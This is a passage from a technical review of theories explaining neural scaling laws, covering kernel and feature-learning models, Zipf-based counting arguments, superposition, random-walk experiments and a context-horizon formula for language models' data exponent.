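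Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied a case in which a fixed kernel has no useful spectrum. Their inputs vary equally in every direction, so the kernel's main eigenvalues are all alike, and Maloney and colleagues had found no scaling law for linear models on such data. Only the target follows a power law, with its power falling as i^(−b).

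The simpler of their two networks multiplies each input by a coefficient uv, the product of two trained numbers. Weight decay penalises u² + v², which is at least 2|uv| for a given product, so it in effect penalises the absolute size of each coefficient. Such a penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the large ones, so the network selects the inputs that matter. The other network squares the activity of its hidden units, and weight decay makes it select whole directions instead of single inputs.

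With noisy answers and well-chosen weight decay, the loss of both networks falls with exponent

(b − 1)/b

over a wide range of dataset sizes. For the second network, the relevant size is D divided by the number of inputs. A well-regularised kernel would achieve the same exponent if its eigenvectors already ranked the target's directions in the right order. Here the network finds the order from the data. With b = 1.5, feature learning turns a curve with no power law into one with an exponent of 0.33.

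In the trained weights, large, separate eigenvalues correspond to parts of the target that the network has learned, and a band of small ones corresponds to fitted noise. If weight decay is too weak, the band eventually dominates and the loss rises, even though the network is still learning new features. Defilippis and colleagues apply equations outside the range in which others have proved them, so their results are not theorems. Simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with the results.

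*Spectral Reach* looks for a related process in larger networks. It measures spectral position, which is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by their total and weighted by how much of the current error signal lies along its eigenvector. In the earlier two-input example, with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, the position is 0.9 if all the remaining error is in the shared answer and 0.1 if it is all in the difference. The researchers calculate the position from the gradients of individual examples, without computing the kernel. This calculation at most doubles the compute needed for training.

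They applied it to small Llama 2-style language models trained on simple stories. As the networks learned directions with smaller eigenvalues, their gradients grew, which partly compensated for the smaller eigenvalues. Models with frozen features lacked this compensation and stalled. The growing kernel in Bordelon and colleagues' model has the same effect, so the finding supports that mechanism in language models, but it doesn't give an exponent.

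### Constants or exponents

Feature learning might matter less as data increase, according to an argument from physics. The renormalisation group is a method for finding which details of a system still matter after its finest parts are repeatedly removed and the rest rescaled. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) used it to recover the known scaling laws for kernels with power-law eigenvalues. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) then added a weak interaction between directions, of the kind a finite width would produce. They found that for large D the system approaches the fixed kernel's behaviour, with calculable corrections. Many different networks would then share the kernel's exponent.

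Their result holds for weak interactions, but the kernels changed substantially in the networks that Vyas and colleagues trained. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also find that the fixed-kernel behaviour becomes unstable for some targets, and call this consistent with the feature-learning model. The agreement is loose because the two thresholds for b differ. With their definition of the target, the instability begins when b is below 1, where the target's total power is infinite. In the feature-learning model, the exponent changes whenever b is below a + 1, which is true of every real dataset discussed above.

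For images, the evidence favours a change in the exponent itself. Vyas and colleagues measured a larger data exponent on two tasks with two architectures, and the experiments on CIFAR-5M found larger exponents for time and compute. These experiments cover a few orders of magnitude at most, so the slope could still slowly approach the kernel's at much larger scales. There is no comparable evidence for parameters, since the main theory assumes the answer.

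The published exponents for language models give indirect evidence of feature learning. With frozen features and no noise, single-pass training has α_N = b − 1 and α_D = (b − 1)/a, so a = α_N/α_D. This ratio is 0.95 in the Chinchilla refit and 0.69 for the two-layer models with standard parameterisation, but a should be above 1. With feature learning, α_D = 2q/(1 + q), and the same refit gives q = 0.22 and a = 1.55, which are ordinary values for a hard task. This agreement doesn't confirm the theory, because two measured exponents can always fix two unknown constants, and the theory assumes squared error and noiseless answers. A real test would be to measure a and b from a language model's kernel before training and then predict both exponents.

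## Power laws from word frequencies, discrete skills and crowded representations

Text consists of discrete tokens, and much of what a language model learns seems to come in separate pieces, such as a country's capital or the rule for continuing a list of numbers. Several theories derive exponents from such pieces without using a smooth manifold or a kernel. Most of them start from Zipf's law, the observation that the i-th most common word in a text occurs about 1/i times as often as the most common one.

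### Learning items one at a time

The simplest of these theories comes from *Learning Curve Theory*. Hutter's learner sees one item per training example, together with its correct label, and memorises both. It then labels every item it has seen correctly and fails on every other. The frequency of item i is

θ_i ∝ i^(−(1+α))

where α is above zero. A test item causes an error only if it is missing from the D training examples, so the expected error is

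Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

Items with a frequency well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared, and those well below it almost certainly haven't. Setting k^(−(1+α)) equal to 1/D shows that the learner knows about

k ≈ D^(1/(1+α))

items. The error is the combined frequency of all the others:

Σ_{i>k} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ k^(−α)/α ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

For α = 0.5 the exponent is one third, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Ignoring constants, the learner acquires 100 items from a thousand examples and 10,000 items from a million, which cuts the error by a factor of 10.

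A kernel whose eigenvalues fell at the same rate would have an exponent of 0.5 for a random teacher and noiseless answers. In the kernel theory, each example gives a little information about every direction, so D examples determine about D directions. The exponent differs here because each example reveals only one item, and most examples repeat common items that the learner has already learned.

The exponent α/(1+α) in this model depends on the frequencies following a power law. If m items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. Label noise adds a separate 1/D term under squared error but does not change the exponent.

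Discrete structure alone doesn't necessarily produce a power law either. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by a hierarchy of random rules. The learning curve for the hierarchical data is S-shaped. The error hardly changes until the training set is large enough to reveal the correlations the rules create, and then it drops.

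Words themselves fit the theory badly, because their frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, which makes both α and the predicted exponent about zero. If α were exactly zero, the frequencies of infinitely many words would add up to infinity, so the law has to break down somewhere. Hutter tested a word-labelling task on 20,469 words from a book, more than half of which appeared only once. A power law described the learning curve reasonably well at first, but for large D the error fell faster because the vocabulary was finite.

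Hutter's toy model would give the data exponent of 0.37 from the Chinchilla refit only if item frequencies fell as i^(−1.59), much faster than word frequencies do. If Hutter's argument applies to language models, the items must be something other than words. Hutter leaves open whether the relation between the frequency and data exponents holds outside the toy model. The model also has no network, so it gives no parameter exponent.

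### Skills in place of words

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the items with quanta, which are units of knowledge or skill such as a single fact or a small algorithm. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

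A network with the first n quanta is missing the tail of that distribution, so its reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and

α_N = α

For data, they assume that a network needs some fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. The last quantum to reach that number has rank D^(1/(1+α)), up to a constant, as in Hutter's model. So

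α_D = α/(1+α) = α_N/(1+α_N)

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" predicts that reducible loss falls as N^(−α) with the number of parameters N and as D^(−α/(α+1)) with the amount of data D. It derives the same data exponent for training on a single pass through the data, provided that the time to learn a quantum, or discrete skill, is inversely proportional to its frequency. With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the data.

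Havrilla and Liao's theory of transformers on manifolds implies the same relation, and in the linear model of Lin and colleagues it is the upper limit on α_D. Confirming the relation would therefore not distinguish the discrete-skills explanation from these alternatives.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Additional bits indicated which subtask applied. The frequency of the kth most common subtask was proportional to k^(−1.4), so α was 0.4. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

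The exponents matched the theory less well than the general picture did. The measured exponent for training time was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, but using this value in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

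They then compared the relation with exponents from earlier studies of real networks. Most of the exponents from one large study had α_D below α_N, as predicted, and Hoffmann's original values were slightly closer to the relation than to α_D = α_N. They judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model. The Chinchilla refit has since removed the support from Hoffmann's values, because its exponents, α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.37, are nearly equal. In the quantisation model, this α_N implies frequencies that fall as k^(−1.35), while this α_D implies k^(−1.59).

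*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantisation model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning each skill when it finishes the previous one, so learning n skills takes time proportional to n. This makes the exponents for parameters and training steps equal, which, according to the paper, is closer to published results. Both models give a parameter exponent of zero when skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k.

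### Looking for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence from language in the Pythia models. If a network gains skills one by one, the loss on a token that depends on a single skill should drop abruptly at some model size. They found tokens like this, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. They attribute this to most tokens depending on many skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to tell apart from one in which learning is gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

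They also tried to measure the frequencies of the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. For each token they calculated the gradient, which determines how training on that token would move the parameters, and then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, although the predicted tokens were all different.

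The theory predicts that the sizes of these groups follow the same power law as the skills. Pythia's parameter exponent was 0.083, which implies group sizes falling as k^(−1.083). The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. The method was off by about 0.3 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4 and the groups gave about −1.1.

The exponent of 0.083 also leaves out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it nearly doubles the exponent, which moves the expected slope to about −1.16. That is closer to −1.24, but the error of 0.2 in the slope is larger than either exponent, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. It does rule out a very steep decay, such as k^(−2).

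### A source for the power law

The quantisation model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. Brill (2024) tries to derive that power law in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, and to bring discrete skills and smooth manifolds into one theory.

Brill pictures the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer at both, and each link is present with probability p. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is one skill. In percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies such random clusters, cluster sizes depend on whether p is above or below a threshold.

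Well above the threshold, one cluster contains most of the linked points. A network then must learn a single function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan. At the threshold, clusters of all sizes exist. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size c falls as c^(−5/2), and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4.

Brill turns cluster sizes into frequencies by treating the share of points in clusters of size c or more, which falls as c^(−1/2), as proportional to a cluster's rank k. Cluster size then falls as k^(−2), so α = 1 and the data exponent is α/(1+α) = 0.5. The parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter counts as an independent degree of freedom. If the degrees of freedom grow only with the network's width, the way width grew with N in the Chinchilla models gives an exponent of 0.387.

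The ranking step is questionable because drawing points at random finds large clusters more often than small ones. If every cluster on the grid is instead listed once, the number of clusters of size c or more falls as c^(−3/2), so the size of the k-th largest cluster falls only as k^(−2/3). The sum over the tail then no longer converges, and the skill argument fails. Brill's simulations do not test this step, because they grow each cluster from a starting point and so favour large clusters in the same way. On those simulated datasets, a nearest-neighbour predictor followed the derived scaling laws well.

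Brill compares 0.5 with the refit's data exponent of 0.37 and concludes that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. Treating the mismatch as room for improvement makes the prediction hard to refute. The theory also has no mechanism that drives p to the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose datasets near it, because data far below the threshold can only be memorised and data far above it are too hard to learn. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured p for text.

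### Word pairs and the time needed to learn them

Another approach keeps real word frequencies and simplifies the prediction task. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone, so it only has to learn a table with one row per word.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how long training takes to fill in this table under squared error. In a vocabulary of d words, let the i-th most common word have a frequency proportional to i^(−s), where s is 1 + α in Hutter's notation. Gradient descent learns each word's row at a rate proportional to the word's frequency, so it has learned roughly t^(1/s) rows after t steps.

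If s is above 1, the remaining loss falls as t to the power −(s−1)/s. This is Hutter's exponent again, with training steps in place of examples. If s is exactly 1, about t rows are done after t steps, and the share of the loss that remains is

1 − ln t / ln d

Each tenfold increase in training removes the same amount of loss, so the loss does not follow a power law. The amount removed is smaller for a larger vocabulary. With 32,000 words and ignoring constants, halving the loss takes about 180 steps, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 11,000. Kunstner and Bach call this the worst case for gradient descent, because the frequencies are very unequal but most of the text still comes from the long tail of rarer words.

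Much of the slowness comes from the optimiser. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however rare the word. When s = 1, its training time grows only as the square root of the vocabulary size, and Kunstner and Bach estimate a hundredfold speed-up over gradient descent at common vocabulary sizes. When s is well above 1, sign descent is slower than gradient descent. The shape of the loss curve therefore depends on both the optimiser and the word frequencies.

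For both results, the curves measured on OpenWebText with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens were close to the predicted ones. The results concern the training loss of a table that one could also compute directly by counting, so they describe the difficulty of optimisation, not of generalisation.

### Word pairs in a narrow model

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, removed optimisation from the problem and limited the model's size instead. Each word gets a fixed random list of w numbers, and the model learns only how to turn these lists into predictions. It has d·w trainable parameters rather than d², and always reaches the best fit its width w allows.

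With plentiful data, the loss caused by the narrow width behaves in one of three ways:

| Word frequencies | Loss due to limited width |
|---|---|
| s above 1 | Falls as w^(−(s−1)) |
| s equal to 1 | Falls as ln(d/w)/ln d while w is much smaller than d |
| s below 1 | Hardly falls until w is comparable with d |

The first row gives the same result as the quantisation model, α_N = α, but its derivation doesn't assume discrete skills. Real text doesn't fit that row, since Enoch and Dohmatob measured s = 0.935 for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 33,000 distinct words, and s = 0.944 for OpenWebText, with about 50,000 distinct tokens.

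At these vocabulary sizes, s = 0.94 behaves much like s = 1. With 50,000 tokens, those beyond rank 500 make up about 40% of the text if s is 1 and nearly half if s is 0.94. The logarithm in the second row is therefore the better approximation, and it is easy to mistake for a power law. It gives a relative loss of 0.43 at a width of 500 and 0.21 at a width of 5,000. A straight-line fit on logarithmic axes would give an exponent of 0.3, even though the local slope roughly doubles over that range, from 0.22 to 0.43.

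Enoch and Dohmatob varied the width and the vocabulary and found that the measured losses closely followed the theory on both datasets. They also suggest that the results for s at or below 1 match the laws of Kaplan and colleagues better than earlier theories do. That claim goes further than the evidence, since the theory has no constant exponent in those cases and the experiments involve no language model other than the bigram model. The random word vectors are another limitation, because a real network learns its vectors and can arrange them to suit the task.

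### More features than dimensions

A language model with a width of a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, along with any more abstract features it uses. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. A fourth feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of them, so its activity also shows up faintly as activity of the features it overlaps. Interpretability researchers call representing more features than there are dimensions superposition.

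Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this crowding produces the scaling law for model size. They used a small network that compresses a list of features into a layer of width w and then reconstructs it. Features later in the list are active less often, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. They controlled how many features the network represented by changing the weight decay.

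With strong weight decay, the network represents the w most common features, each in its own direction, and ignores the others. The loss is the combined frequency of the ignored features, so it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If they fall as i^(−s) with s above 1, the loss falls as w^(−(s−1)), as in the other counting arguments.

With weight growth in place of decay, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Its size follows from geometry. Take a vector of length 1 in w dimensions. The squares of its w components add up to 1, so the average square is 1/w. The component along another feature's direction is the overlap with that feature, so for directions spread evenly

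average squared overlap = 1/w

The error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between features, so the loss falls as 1/w, where w is the number of dimensions. Arranging the features more cleverly doesn't help much, because when they far outnumber the dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of about 1/w or more.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the exponent stayed close to 1 whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. It rose above 1 only when the frequencies fell steeply, because the loss then came mostly from rare, weakly represented features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds that the network adapts its representation to unequal frequencies, so the loss itself still depends on them.

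Bahri and colleagues also derived an exponent of one in width, but their result requires scarce data and comes from the randomness of the starting weights. In the superposition account, data are unlimited and width is the bottleneck, yet the exponent still doesn't depend on the data. This contradicts Bahri and colleagues' expectation that resolution-limited exponents vary with the dataset.

### From width to parameters

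Liu and colleagues compared the prediction with four families of open-weight language models and reported quantitative agreement. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the fitted exponent in width was 0.91 ± 0.04. The corresponding exponent in N depends on how the models' depth grows with their width.

| Growth of N with width | If the loss falls as 1/w | With the measured 0.91 |
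|---|---|---|
| w², fixed depth | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| w^2.58, Brill's estimate for Chinchilla | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| w³, depth proportional to width | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The middle row agrees with the parameter exponent of 0.35 in the Chinchilla refit, and the last row gives the one third that Liu and Gore predict. No other theory of the parameter exponent comes this close without measuring some property of the text. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because wider models in these families are usually deeper as well. If depth also reduces the loss, the exponent from a fit in width alone includes the effect of depth.

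Models of fixed depth avoid this problem, but they fit the theory less well. The two-layer language models of Barkeshli and colleagues differ only in width. Over the range they trained, N including embeddings grew roughly as w^1.2, so their parameter exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of about 0.4. Under maximal update parameterisation, the width exponent is about 0.65. Both are well below 0.91. Each model was trained in a single pass over limited data, so slow training may have hidden part of the benefit of width, but the theory doesn't predict how much.

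*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the related criticism that the evidence for superposition in language models comes from the output layer, where each token has its own vector and one can measure how much the vectors overlap. This evidence supports the idea that the output layer is crowded, but it doesn't show that crowding limits the loss of the whole network. The review proposes checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss responds to a change in width or in the features' frequencies.

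### Power-law curves from data without a power law

Most of the counting arguments depend on a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues removed it in their random-walk experiments. Their main graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links placed at random, so all nodes have similar numbers of links. A walk moves along a randomly chosen link at each step, and two-layer transformers learn to predict the next node.

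Counting gives a baseline for this task. Estimating a distribution over m outcomes from D_v observations costs about (m − 1)/(2D_v) nats of extra loss. A node with frequency p supplies pD observations, and it also has weight p in the average loss, so p cancels. Summing over nodes gives

extra loss ≈ (transitions − nodes)/(2D)

Each link can be followed in both directions, so the graph has 106,584 transitions and the extra loss is about 49,000/D. At D = 10 million tokens, that is 0.005 nats. The exponent is 1, as it is for any model that estimates a fixed number of quantities from plentiful data.

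The transformers' exponent for data was 0.75 on average, and it varied by only about 0.01 between model sizes. Their loss therefore approached its limit more slowly than simple counting would. The exponent for parameters was 1.03. Barkeshli and colleagues ran the same experiment on other graphs:

| Graph | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
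| Random, 8,000 nodes, unequal link probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes, unequal link probabilities | 2.17 | 0.85 |
| Power law in the number of links, 8,000 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |

On the largest graph with equal probabilities, the data exponent was above 1, so the loss fell faster than counting allows. One possible reason is that a network only has to learn which links exist when all the links from a node are equally likely, and counting doesn't take this into account. The exponent dropped to 0.85 when the probabilities were unequal, which fits this explanation.

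These results refute the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They also rule out Hutter's mechanism for this task, since memorising a finite set of equally common items would give an exponential curve, and allowing for the randomness of the walk would give an exponent of 1. Adding a power law to the graph's links hardly changed the data exponent, lowered the parameter exponent from 1.03 to 0.82, and made the fits in N somewhat worse.

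A power law in the data may still cause the scaling seen in language models. The kernel account could still hold for random graphs if power laws develop in the trained network's internal activations. Barkeshli and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. The superposition account doesn't require a power law in the data, but nobody has yet worked out what it predicts for random walks.

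The values in the table may not be lasting exponents either. They change a lot with the size of the graph, even when its structure stays the same, and they depended on careful searches over training settings. The evidence for power laws is a comparison with exponential curves, which fitted the data about 24 times worse on the main graph when D varied and about 7 times worse when N varied. An exponential is a weak alternative, and a slowly bending curve might have fitted as well as the power law.

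### From random walks towards language

Barkeshli and colleagues also approached language in steps. They started with word pairs, generated by a random walk over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens with probabilities from educational web text. To keep the task manageable, they dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left 33 million. They then used text generated by small transformers trained on the same web pages, and finally the web text itself. All the networks trained on these data had two layers and used maximal update parameterisation.

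| Training data | Estimated entropy per token (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent is half as large for real text as for word pairs, and most of the drop comes with the first step beyond pairs. The data exponent changes much less, and rare pairs may explain why it is already low for word pairs. Counting pairs gives an exponent of 1 only after nearly all of the 33 million pairs have appeared many times. Until then, more data helps mostly by adding missing pairs, much as in Hutter's model.

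The word-pair row also tests the theory for narrow models. Enoch and Dohmatob predict that, with random word vectors, the loss falls roughly as a logarithm of the width. In transformers with learned vectors, the loss on real word pairs followed the clearest power law of all these experiments, with an exponent near 1. This suggests that learning the vectors changes the form of the scaling law and not just its coefficient, although the two set-ups also differ in architecture and loss function.

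## Predicting a language model's data exponent from text statistics

A model of word pairs predicts each token from only the one before it. Earlier tokens also help predict real text, but a model needs more data to learn from tokens further back. Cagnetta and colleagues use this to derive a formula for the data exponent. Their formula requires two measurements on the text and no constant fitted to the learning curve.

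### Two measurements

The first is H_n, the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. A model that sees only n tokens can't have a lower average loss than this. Extra context never raises H_n, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls as

H_n − E ∝ n^(−γ)

where E is the entropy with unlimited context, which is also the irreducible loss.

This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1951 Claude Shannon published guessing experiments on how readers' uncertainty about what comes next changes as they see more of the preceding text. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted the results as a power law. According to *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), the hypothesis holds that prediction keeps improving with more context throughout the measured range. Dębowski (2026), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*,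 also derives neural scaling from the hypothesis, but leaves open why the entropy of text should follow a power law.

The second measurement is the correlation between tokens n places apart. For each pair of tokens, it is how often the second appears n places after the first, minus how often that would happen by chance. If two tokens each make up 1% of the text, the second would appear n places after the first by chance at 0.01% of positions. If it actually does so at 0.03% of positions, the difference is 0.0002. The differences for all pairs form a table, whose largest singular value measures the strength of the strongest pattern in it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

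### The prediction horizon

A training set of D tokens gives only estimates of these frequencies, with random errors of about 1/√D. Leaving out constants, a correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if

n^(−β) > D^(−1/2)

The greatest distance at which this holds is the prediction horizon:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The theory assumes that a model can't learn to use tokens beyond the horizon, and that it uses those within it well. Its loss is then about H_n at n = n*, so

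L(D) − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

and the data exponent is

α_D = γ/(2β)

With β = 0.88, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much data. With γ = 0.325, that cuts the reducible loss by 20%.

A real model won't make full use of a token as soon as its correlation becomes visible. The n-th token back becomes visible at about D_n ∝ n^(2β), and the theory lets the remaining shortfall shrink as (D_n/D)^δ. Since that token is worth about n^(−γ−1) in loss, the total shortfall is

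Σ_{n<n*} n^(−γ−1) · (n^(2β)/D)^δ

If δ is above γ/(2β), this sum falls at the same rate as the horizon term, and the exponent stays at γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the sum falls only as D^(−δ) and dominates the loss. The exponent therefore depends on the text alone only if models learn quickly enough within the horizon.

### Results on stories and encyclopaedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on subsets of each dataset. The basic model had about 98 million parameters, and for WikiText-103 they also tried models with 274 and 600 million. They checked whether a larger model would do better, to help ensure that performance was limited by the amount of data. They also trained models with the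 newer LLaMA design on TinyStories.

Each model was trained on its slice for several passes, with the number of passes and other settings tuned for the lowest validation loss. D is therefore the number of distinct tokens, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with subsets of their data.

Counting token pairs gives β directly, but there are too many possible contexts to estimate γ by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used L_n, the loss of the model trained on the most data when it is given n tokens of context. L_n is an upper bound on H_n, and for small n it had almost stopped falling as D grew. On TinyStories, they fitted γ over contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, and the different model designs gave compatible values.

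| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The predictions are 0.325/(2 × 0.88) and 0.265/(2 × 0.94). An earlier version of the paper had γ values of 0.34 and 0.27, which give 0.19 and 0.14. At each dataset size, the fits use the lowest loss among models with different context lengths.

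The predicted ranges overlap all the fitted ranges, but the predictions are given with one standard error and the fits with 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the TinyStories prediction. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from β.

The WikiText value of γ is also uncertain. Only the first few values of L_n had clearly converged, so the central estimate uses just three points. Three points give little information about the error of the fit, so Cagnetta and colleagues added a fourth to estimate it.

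Havrilla and Liao had also predicted a data exponent for TinyStories to within 0.02, from the dimension of a model's activations, but they measured an exponent of about 0.15 rather than 0.18. Two unrelated formulas can each match a learning curve on the same dataset, so agreement on one or two exponents is modest evidence for either formula.

### One curve for every context length

The theory also predicts in more detail how L_n depends on D for each n. Longer contexts need more data before they help, but they eventually lead to a lower loss. If the theory is right, the curves of L_n against D for different n differ only in scale, so plotting n^γ · L_n against D/n^(2β) should put them all on a single curve.

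For the GPT-2-style models, the curves overlapped on both datasets. Part of this overlap is built in, because γ comes from the heights at which the curves level off. The horizontal alignment does test the prediction, because β comes from token-pair counts, without any model. On TinyStories, the match visibly worsened when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its error range of 0.82 to 0.94.

The LLaMA-style models were an exception. Their curves aligned best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. That value would give α_D = 0.25, but their overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy comes from the limited range of the data or from the architecture, and leave it for later work. It weakens the claim that the measured β governs learning, at least for that architecture.

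Models with different maximum context lengths provide another check. As the theory requires, their losses followed the same power law as long as the predicted horizon was much shorter than the context. In that range, the models had too little data to benefit from a longer context window.

### From artificial grammars to English

The horizon argument began with artificial languages. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a random grammar generates each string as a tree. The top symbol expands into s symbols, each of those into s more, and so on down to the tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely expansions. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can recover a string's hidden structure. The paper found that networks could learn to classify such strings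 with an amount of data that grows as a power of the string's length, not exponentially.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, extended the analysis to predicting the last token. The data needed to memorise every possible context grows exponentially with the context's length. A more efficient learner can group short strings that correlate with the last token in the same way, since the same hidden symbol must have produced them. Replacing the strings in each group with their hidden symbol shortens the context, and the learner can repeat the step one level up.

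Each level up the tree divides the correlation by m and multiplies the distance by s, which makes β = ln m/ln s. It also multiplies the excess entropy by f = m/v^(s−1), the share of all possible s-symbol strings that the grammar allows, so γ = ln(1/f)/ln s. The formula γ/(2β) then gives

α_D = ln(1/f)/(2 ln m)

which is the exponent that Cagnetta and Wyart derived. For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, f is one quarter, β is 3, γ is 2 and α_D is one third. Each new level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the excess loss to a quarter. The loss falls in steps, and transformers trained on these strings showed steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data. The power law describes the overall trend across the steps.

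*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* made some of the grammar's rules much more common than others, following Zipf's law. For next-token prediction, the exponent at large D still depended only on the hierarchy, so it would be wrong to attribute the exponent to word frequencies in this model.

Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea on real text, using single characters as tokens. In Shakespeare's plays, correlations fell with an exponent β of about 1.4, so the horizon should grow as D^(1/2.8). This correctly predicted how much data models with short contexts needed before they stopped improving, and a similar test on Wikipedia articles also worked. But they took α_D from the learning curve. The 2026 theory replaces that fit with a separate measurement of γ.

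### Must a correlation be visible first?

Pairwise correlations are only a proxy for what a model can learn. If the next token depended on whether two earlier tokens matched, it might correlate with neither token alone, even though the pair would determine it. A model could in principle still learn this dependence. The theory assumes that such dependences don't control the overall rate of learning in real text.

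The artificial grammars show that the correlation threshold can also depend on the network. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and convolutional networks on the same strings. With s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, the measured losses matched the predicted exponents of 0.5 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a rule it learns from nearby tokens also works on distant ones. It can then use correlations between hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between tokens. When the researchers kept the local connections but let the weights differ between positions, the advantage disappeared after the first two steps.

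The convolutional networks in that study had one layer for each level of the tree, and nobody can match a network to English in this way. Still, the result means that text statistics alone can't determine the exponent for every possible learner. Cagnetta and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper and suggest that a different architecture might have a larger exponent on natural language too. They expect many deep architectures to share the exponent γ/(2β) and differ only in their coefficients. Kernel methods and shallow networks probably don't share it, because they fail to learn even simple artificial grammars.

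In the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues studied, only the current node helps to predict the next one, so H_n stops falling at n = 1. The loss still fell with a data exponent of 0.75, even though there was no horizon to extend. This doesn't contradict the theory, because all the improvement came from better use of a token already within the horizon. But the theory has no formula for that exponent, δ, so it has to be measured.

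Nakaishi (2026), in slides on the 2026 paper (*SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド*), praises the derivation but points out that it does not explain why language models learn to use structure so soon after the correlations become visible, or why the statistics of text follow power laws.

### The missing irreducible loss

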